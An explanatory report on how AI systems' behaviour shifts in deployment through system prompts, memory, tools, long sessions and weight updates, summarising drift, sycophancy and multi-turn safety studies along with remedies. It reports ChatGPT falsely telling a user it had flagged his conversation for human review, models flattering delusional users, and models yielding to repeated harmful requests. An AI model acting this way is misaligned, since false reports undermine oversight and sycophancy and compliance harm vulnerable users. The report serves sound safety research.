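# Governing the deployment conditions of AI systems whose behaviour changes in use

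## What are deployment conditions, and how can an AI system change in use?

Deployment conditions are the circumstances of an AI model's use that can change its behaviour without retraining. They include the standing instructions a company writes for the model, the information the company keeps about each user, the tools it connects to the model, the length of a session, the safeguards around the model, and the people and places the product serves. The same model can answer differently at the two-hundredth turn of a conversation than at the first, or with a user's history than without it. Companies and government institutes test models before release under a limited set of conditions, but customers then use them under many others. This raises the question of whether deployment conditions need rules.

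### Models, systems and context

A model is a trained neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training sets. A system is the model together with the prompts, memory, tools, filters and interface that a company builds around it. For example, OpenAI offered the model GPT-4o in its product ChatGPT, which is a system.

A language model produces its next output from the text in its context window, which holds instructions and earlier turns as well as the latest message. According to Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, everything in an answer comes from either the model's trained weights or its current context. Anthropic's flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in context, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The model keeps no running record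 of a conversation, so the software sends the whole window again on every turn. At turn 200, the model therefore starts afresh on a much longer text than at turn 1.

Much of that text does not come from the user. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages, such as a tone, a name or a list of forbidden subjects. Persistent memory is information from earlier sessions that the software adds to the context of later ones. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software adds the note to a new conversation before the user's first message.

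Tools are functions outside the model, such as web search, a calendar or a program that runs code. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators define AI agents, describes how a model uses tools. The model generates text, and the surrounding software interprets part of it as a command, executes it and adds the result to the context. This cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. A system that runs this loop in pursuit of a goal is an agent. A session is one continuous run of turns or actions, and its trajectory is the whole sequence of those turns or actions.

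### Changes within a session

Behaviour can change while the weights stay the same, because every turn adds text to the context. Drift is a gradual change of this kind away from what the developer specified or tested.

Applications also remove text from the context. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns first, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Others use compaction. When a conversation nears the context limit, the app holds back the user's next message, has the model summarise the conversation, and continues from the summary, which may lack some details. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes agents whose software repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses the context while they work.

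Users, tool results and the model's own earlier replies all fill the window, then, but the company that runs the system decides what stays in it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually detailed case from spring 2026, when users of the company's programming agent complained of worse results. Anthropic found three causes:

- On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. The aim was to shorten long waits.
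- On 26 March it had shipped a change to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, and the agent carried on without the record of why it had made its earlier edits.
- On 16 April it had added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance from that line.

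Customers who called the models directly, through Anthropic's programming interface, saw no effect from any of this.

A user sees the messages on the screen, but rarely the system prompt or the reasoning that the software has pruned. The company can access all of it, but Anthropic still took more than a week to find the bug, which had gone unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by its own staff. Undoing the change was simpler. A user can open a new session, and a company can restore the old setting or repair the code, as Anthropic did on 7, 10 and 20 April, but neither step reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending an email.

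### Changes that carry over between sessions

A new session clears the conversation history but leaves persistent memory in place. OpenAI introduced "saved memories" in ChatGPT in April 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a redesigned memory feature, describes those early memories as notes that the system wrote during a conversation in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also reviewed past chats and written memories without being asked, and the redesign bases the whole feature on that process.

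Users seem to have rarely asked for even the early notes. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a share of over 95% in chat histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched the message just before each memory update for a command such as "remember this", in four languages and allowing for typing errors, and counted the update as automatic if they found none. This method misses unusually worded requests, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but it is very unlikely that users requested most of the updates.

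Users cannot inspect everything that ChatGPT's memory feature draws on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory summary may omit some details and sources, and the list of sources beneath an answer may omit some of what shaped it. Parents can manage some of the controls on a linked teenager's account, and administrators can manage some in a workplace.

Deleting a chat does not delete a separate memory that ChatGPT made from it. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the chat, the memory, and any file or connected app that contains the same fact. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject but deletes nothing. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats.

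Stored state can change a system's abilities as well as its record of a person. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) gave two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, an external store that turned each completed episode into written rules. The models' success rates rose as the store filled but stayed level without it. Each model also beat its own baseline when it used the store the other had built. Both authors work for The Memory Company, which has an interest in the result, but the exchange of stores is informative because it shows that the acquired skill is held in the text and remains when the model is replaced.

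Tablan and Taylor use the term continual learning when software adds old text to a new prompt. Osmond and Jego object to such language because this leaves the network unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) likewise reserves the term for changes to the weights.

### Changes to the weights

Most developers change weights in discrete releases. They freeze a model, test it and put it into service, then train and test a successor separately. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. Users had unknowingly contributed to the change, because OpenAI had used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down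 ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI thinks this signal probably strengthened the model's tendency to agree.

People outside OpenAI had little information about the update apart from the model's answers. OpenAI had expected a subtle effect and had not proactively announced the update, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little information. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it altered the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that builds its app on someone else's model can restore an earlier version only if the developer keeps it available.

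New versions of an AI system can be released within hours of each other. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on its users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after putting each one through a set of tests.

In continual learning in the strict sense, a model's weights change while it serves users. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought this was still some way off for the leading models. Users would help cause the change just by accepting or rejecting answers, and an evaluator who had examined the original model could not examine later versions without continuing access. According to the Initiative, an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody has a reliable method for removing a harmful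 pattern from the weights. An operator who has kept earlier copies of the model can still go back to one, but loses everything the model has learned since.

Updating a model in service also creates an administrative problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, adversarial tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of parameter values. Whether the updated model legally counts as a new system is a separate question.

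### What a test covers

A little notation helps to keep these changes apart. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, treats a model as a probability distribution over outputs, given its weights and the context that reaches it. He divides the state behind that context into history, memory and the environment, which includes the available tools. With the system prompt as a term of its own, this becomes:

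**y ~ P(y | θ, s, m, h, k)**

Here y is the output, θ the weights, s the system prompt, m the persistent memory, h the history of the session including the latest message, and k the tools. The sign ~ means that the system draws y at random from the distribution P, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. A long conversation changes h. Stored notes change m, which carries over to the next session, while h resets. A new release changes θ. The company can edit s and k at any time. Other settings, such as reasoning effort, could be added as further terms.

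A test samples only some combinations of these values. Suppose a developer wants to cover five system prompts, four kinds of stored memory, five conversation lengths and four sets of tools. That makes 400 combinations for each test question, and real memories vary far more than four kinds can represent. In use, the system will encounter combinations that the developer did not list. Qiu points out that a model's behaviour can therefore change after it has passed its safety evaluation, even if θ stays the same. He recommends that incident records identify the memory entry, tool output or model update that preceded a harmful decision, and that operators make rollbacks of stored state auditable separately from rollbacks of weights.

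### One model in two products

Two companies might license the same model. One might sell a homework helper to schools, and the other might run a companion app, a conversational system that can sustain something like a relationship with its user. The table lists plausible settings for each product and the party that normally controls each setting.

| Condition | Homework helper | Companion app | Who normally sets it |
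|---|---|---|---|
| Model version (θ) | Same | Same | Model developer; the app company may choose among versions |
| System prompt and persona (s) | Patient tutor, school subjects only | Named character, warm and informal | App company; sometimes the user |
| Persistent memory (m) | Off | Months of personal notes | App company designs it, the software writes most entries, the user can edit some |
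| Session length (h) | Ends with the exercise | No limit | App company sets any cap; the user decides when to stop |
| Tools (k) | Calculator, textbook search | Image generator, phone notifications | App company; the user may connect accounts |
| Reasoning effort | High | Low, for quick replies | App company sets the default; the user may change it |
| Safeguards | Filter for off-topic requests | Filter for self-harm | Model developer and app company |
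| Users and setting | Pupils in a classroom | Adults alone at home | App company, through marketing and age checks |

A user might send the same message, "I failed my chemistry test and I feel like giving up," to both products. The helper receives it after six turns about chemical equations, with an instruction to stay with schoolwork. The companion app receives it after two hundred turns, with an instruction to be affectionate and stored notes about a recent break-up. Both products use the same weights, but every other term in the formula differs, so good results for the helper would be weak evidence about the companion.

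The table may overstate how much control people have over settings they can change, because whoever picks the default usually determines the condition in practice. After Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code, it added start-up notices and a visible selector so that people could raise it again, but most users stayed at medium. Osmond and Jego want regulators to concentrate on system prompts, tool permissions and the code that runs the loop, because developers choose these and an auditor can examine them. This approach suits s and k better than m and h, because a company designs the memory feature and may cap the session, but the contents accumulate from what each user says.

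### Safety decisions and product decisions

A safety decision is one that can stop or limit a release because of harm, while a product decision is one that a company makes for usefulness, appeal and revenue. Anthropic made a product decision when it changed the effort default, trading some quality for shorter waits.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify as a product or a safety matter. Before it, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while the company assessed personality through general quality checks and small customer trials. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because customers in the trial liked it. After the rollback, the company voluntarily committed to treating personality and other behavioural issues as grounds for blocking a launch, which moved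 one deployment condition from the product side to the safety side. Companies, regulators and researchers have not agreed on whether session length, memory, personas and tools should also be treated as safety matters.

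## How far does behaviour shift during a long conversation?

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an early method of measuring drift, in which two copies of one model talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One prompt might require replies in French and the other a joyful tone. At every round, the researchers also replaced the latest message with a fixed test question and used a short program to score the answer, for example by the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted within the eight rounds.

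Both models are long out of date, and a lapse from French into English does little harm. Studies from 2026 cover newer models, much longer conversations and more serious behaviour. Their results differ in the size of the shift, its timing and even its direction, partly because the researchers measured different things.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Companies train chatbots to act as helpful, harmless assistants, but a model can drift from this character even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They studied three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

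The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts. An AI judge identified answers that did not fit the character. The researchers discarded these and averaged the model's activations over the rest, which gave each character a position in the model's internal space. They located the ordinary assistant in the same way. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to the ordinary assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and bards lie near the other. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

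They then tracked each model's position on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the models stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved much further away. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

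Where a reply fell on the axis depended largely on the latest user message, which alone let a statistical model account for 53–77% of the variation. The message accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models in the assistant character, while emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice drew them out of it. Coding sessions consist largely of the first kind of message, so the models keep returning to the assistant character. In one example, Qwen was playing an insider trader, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused one in half of the attempts.

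Drift in this sense is therefore partly a change of topic, and it is only loosely related to harm. The further a model was from its assistant persona after one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

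Fifteen turns is a short session for a programming agent. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. At various points, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how closely each answer kept to the tone of a programming assistant, from 0 to 3.

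Ding and colleagues also asked every question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap cannot come from length alone. In their main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations read the same session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. For 17 of the 23, the gap was at least 0.30 points in either direction. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models are not consistently steadier. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them.

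Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session, or real text in shuffled order, had a similar effect. Compacting the history into a summary barely changed the gap, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 compactions. The models seem to have adopted a different tone soon after reading real coding work and kept it.

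This kind of drift is fairly mild. A model that had drifted might say it prefers Python, while a fresh copy would say it has no preferences. There were some practical problems. Four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command without commentary, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. But when models continued the original task with their tools, the real history helped them, probably because it contained file names and error messages they needed.

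The size of the effect is also uncertain. Five AI judges scored the same answers and ranked the models similarly, but they disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that Claude had written, so the result shows how models respond to another model's transcript and may not show how far each would drift in its own session.

### A harmful request, repeated

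Safety declined much more sharply when a user kept pressing for something dangerous. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

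For the shorter conversations, each side produced two alternatives at every turn, which gave 2,048 complete paths per run. For the longer ones, the researchers followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. Depth counts messages from both sides, so a depth of 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and a depth of 101 is its 51st. The table shows the share of replies the classifier labelled safe.

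| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. The models were small and were tested on only two harmful requests, so the percentages should not be applied to the leading commercial systems. The fact that the share fell in models from all three developers is more informative.

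### Drift back towards the default

Drift can also make a system milder. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) compared two system-prompted personas, one sarcastic and one cold and impersonal, with the same models' default behaviour. The study tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 scripts of 100 user messages each. The scripts were identical in every condition, so the user messages could not become more or less hostile in response to the model. An AI judge scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

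Both personas started out distinct and then faded. The sarcastic persona's average distance from the default fell from 2.78 points in the early turns to 1.16 in the late ones for DeepSeek-V3, and from 2.84 to 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini. For Gemini it fell only from 3.80 to 3.65. The cold persona became warmer and more humanlike in all three models. Its distance from the default fell less than the sarcastic persona's in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but more in Gemini, from 2.97 to 2.51. Both personas faded faster in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment.

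For the sarcastic persona, this drift reduced harm. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini dropped almost two points on the harm scale over 100 turns. Drift in the cold persona is more of a problem, because a clinic or bank could have good reasons to want an assistant that does not sound like a friend. Even if its system prompt asked for one, the assistant would gradually depart from that instruction in long conversations with customers.

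### Length, topic and persistence

A long conversation contains more text than a short one, and the user may also have pressed the same point more often or moved on to more personal subjects. These influences are hard to separate, and the experiments only partly do so.

Length alone seems to have little effect on tone, since Ding and colleagues' filler text did not produce the shift that real sessions did. Topic matters a great deal. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which a user becomes increasingly distressed, with and without delusional beliefs. Every model failed to respond safely in less than 6% of the cases without delusions. When the user was delusional, the models split into a safer and a less safe group, and some smaller open-source models largely stopped intervening. Models that respond to delusions may still be slow to do so. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating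 Delusions* (2026) reports large differences in how soon models treated a user's beliefs as possible psychosis, and in whether they kept to that assessment.

The effect of persistence has not yet been separated from that of conversation length. In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated, each additional turn was also another attempt to obtain the same harmful help, and they say that they did not isolate the number of turns. A useful comparison would be a conversation in which the harmful request first appears after fifty harmless exchanges.

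The most realistic evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed each stretch, usually about 20 messages long, to newer models and scored the new replies. They then repeated the test with earlier messages from the same conversations included. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the earlier messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

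Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier assistant messages, because models might simply copy bad replies already in the conversation. In their analysis of GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages still raised the rate of relationship-like behaviour, such as expressions of romantic attachment, by about 6 percentage points and that of delusional behaviour by about 4. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy or active help with harm. The extra messages also contained more of the user's own beliefs, so this is the effect of a longer history with a particular person, which a companion app would accumulate.

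### Why behaviour drifts

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms, which could operate together. The simplest is that instructions lose influence as the context grows. When a language model produces a token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to all the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. Li and colleagues measured the share that went to the system prompt:

**π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ**

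Here t is the number of tokens so far, n is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and each α is the attention weight on one token. In LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If all weights were equal, the share would instead fall gradually as tokens accumulated. A 100-token prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one. The difference suggests that the arrival of someone else's text matters more than the number of tokens.

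Li and colleagues called this attention decay and tested a remedy, split-softmax, which increases the attention given to the system prompt. It preserved the instructions with less loss of performance than two alternatives, one of which repeated the prompt before every user message. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it, because extra attention might strengthen even an instruction that had not faded. Attention decay cannot explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured in conversation, because their models had no system prompt.

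A second mechanism is learning from the conversation itself. Language models continue patterns in the preceding text, including their own earlier replies, so a partial concession can serve as an example for the next reply. In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the simulated user's messages became milder after about the 30th or 40th message, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with the accumulated history driving the decline, although a mild message can still pursue a dangerous goal indirectly.

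The third mechanism is training that rewards agreement. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, which probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. This could explain why sarcastic and cold personas become warmer. It explains less well why they change during a conversation, because a sycophantic model could agree with everything from the first turn. However, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that agreement can increase as a model receives more context from an interaction.

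Training may also determine where a conversation ends up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations from different models began alike but diverged, and each settled into a style characteristic of its model, whatever the topic. The same happened when the copies did not have to take opposite sides.

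### Simulated users and AI judges

Most of these experiments use a model to play the user, which makes long conversations easier to produce, but that model may cause some of the drift. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each model's style shifted towards its partner's. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using three different models as users. Reani and colleagues avoided it with fixed scripts, but a fixed script cannot react to the assistant. The replayed messages in *DelusionEval* have a similar weakness, because real people wrote them in response to a different model.

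AI judges are another source of error. Reani and colleagues compared their AI judge with five human raters. Its scores correlated closely with the raters' scores for harm (0.88) and empathic language (0.97), but only moderately for humanlike presentation (0.54), which was half of the study's measure of the cold persona. In *DelusionEval*, the judging method had agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time. A judge that is equally strict throughout a conversation would distort the level of a score more than its trend. But a judge that reads the whole conversation may become stricter as the earlier messages become more alarming, which could make a model appear to drift when it has not. Having people score a sample of early and late replies, without the surrounding conversation, would help detect this error.

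### Reminders and limits on activations

The easiest way to reduce drift is to repeat the instructions. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Waiting for drift to appear before repeating the instructions worked no better than repeating them on a fixed schedule.

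A more elaborate method reduced drift by 87%. A separate model received ratings of the student's recent behaviour and wrote a short correction if, for example, the student had begun to seem too attentive. The 87% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the corrections targeted the same 18 questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure drift. No method removed the drift entirely.

Ding and colleagues inserted a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens into their coding sessions, and nearly all models returned almost to the top score. But the exchange included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge was scoring for. On separate tests of output format, an exchange with the same structure but no reminder of the assistant's identity worked just as well, so the interruption itself may account for much of the recovery.

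Developers can also intervene inside the network. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it. They call this activation capping:

**h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)**

In this formula, h is the activation at one layer of the network, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length one and τ is 10. At a position of 12, the last term is zero and nothing changes. At a position of 7, the last term is −3, so the formula adds three units in the assistant's direction, which raises the position to 10.

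The researchers set the minimum at about the average position of ordinary assistant answers and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That reduction was measured on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona at the start, so it does not show how well the cap protects over a long conversation. The evidence on gradual drift is a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it treated the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

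Only someone who runs the model's weights can apply a cap of this kind, whereas any app company can insert a reminder. Lu and colleagues also did not test leading commercial models or models that reason before they answer, so they leave open how well capping would work in the most widely used products.

### Long conversations outside the laboratory

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 are an extreme case. Brooks had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a delusional state before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of it (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of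 the world depended on him.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him repeatedly that it had flagged the exchange for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to detect harmful patterns in chatbot replies. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and that more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, these figures come from a single sample of 200 messages. They measure how sycophantic ChatGPT was in that sample, but not whether it became more so over the three weeks. Gemini may have helped because it was a different model or because it lacked the long shared history.

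*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. But such messages may also make conversations longer by encouraging people to keep talking. Many participants came from a support group, so the sample cannot show how common these experiences are among ordinary users.

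OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a crisis hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. The admission is still credible because the company could see far more conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from exaggerating the fault.

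OpenAI later reported better results. In October 2025 it said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. Both figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

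Outside testing supports the claim of progress, although not for every developer. When Moore and colleagues replayed conversation histories, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Among Anthropic's models, relationship-like behaviour was more common in the larger Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) than in Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). This comparison used histories of at most 20 messages. GPT-5.4 therefore starts out much better than GPT-4o, but the tests with longer histories suggest that it may still become less safe over several hundred messages.

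## What changes when a system keeps memory, works for days or learns from use?

Most of the drift described so far comes from the conversation history, which a new chat clears. Stored memories and any changes to the model's weights remain. If an agent works unattended for days, there may be nobody watching who could restart it.

### Memory and agreement with the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models become more agreeable when they know something about the user. Over two weeks, 38 US college students each put about 90 of their own everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the person asking had behaved badly in all ten.

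Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile made from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
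| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a condensed profile had a much larger effect than the whole history. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, a company could reduce the effect by rewording its prompt. Gemini and Llama also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the change did not depend on personal information.

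*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) compared chat history with three commercial memory products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In short generated conversations, a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morals. A model then answered a question on which that misconception would lead to the wrong option. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

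GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the conversation in its context. When it instead had notes that a memory system had extracted from the same conversation, the rate was 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The products seem to have kept the user's claim and lost the assistant's correction. When the assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions hardly changed with Mem0 (43.7% to 42.1%) but fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, whose notes apparently preserved some of the criticism. When the user also accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. But if the user had been right, the stored notes corrected 72–87% of the moral answers that the model had initially got wrong, so the models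 followed the notes whether or not they were true.

A single false memory can make a model more sycophantic and less accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing one before factual questions. In one example, the user remembered learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With the false memories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

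*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage (bringing irrelevant personal facts into an answer). The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that reliably caused failures, and counted a case as failed if any one of a model's three answers was bad, so these rates are not estimates of ordinary use. Turning memory off substantially reduced the sycophancy failures.

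Their test of a possible remedy is more useful to a company designing a memory feature. The software gave the models only memories whose text was similar enough to the user's question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to 0%. But the models then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%.

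### Agents that accumulate experience

An agent may make more mistakes over time only because its work gets harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with an email agent and a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the collapse approached.

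To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers stopped the stream of tasks at regular points and gave the agent the same 40 test requests, once with its memory and once without. They did not let it store the tests. They then calculated:

**q(ℓ) = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n**

ℓ is the number of past tasks in memory and n is the number of test requests. U is 1 for a request if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. Otherwise U is 0. If 12 of the 40 requests met all three conditions, q would be 0.3.

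In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, q usually rose as ordinary work accumulated, without any attacker. It reached 0.3–0.5 for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 0.1–0.2 for one that kept only recent items. The researchers had chosen requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, which inflates these levels. With randomly chosen requests, q was lower but still rose. Because q excludes cases where memory made an unsafe answer safe, it does not measure the net effect of memory.

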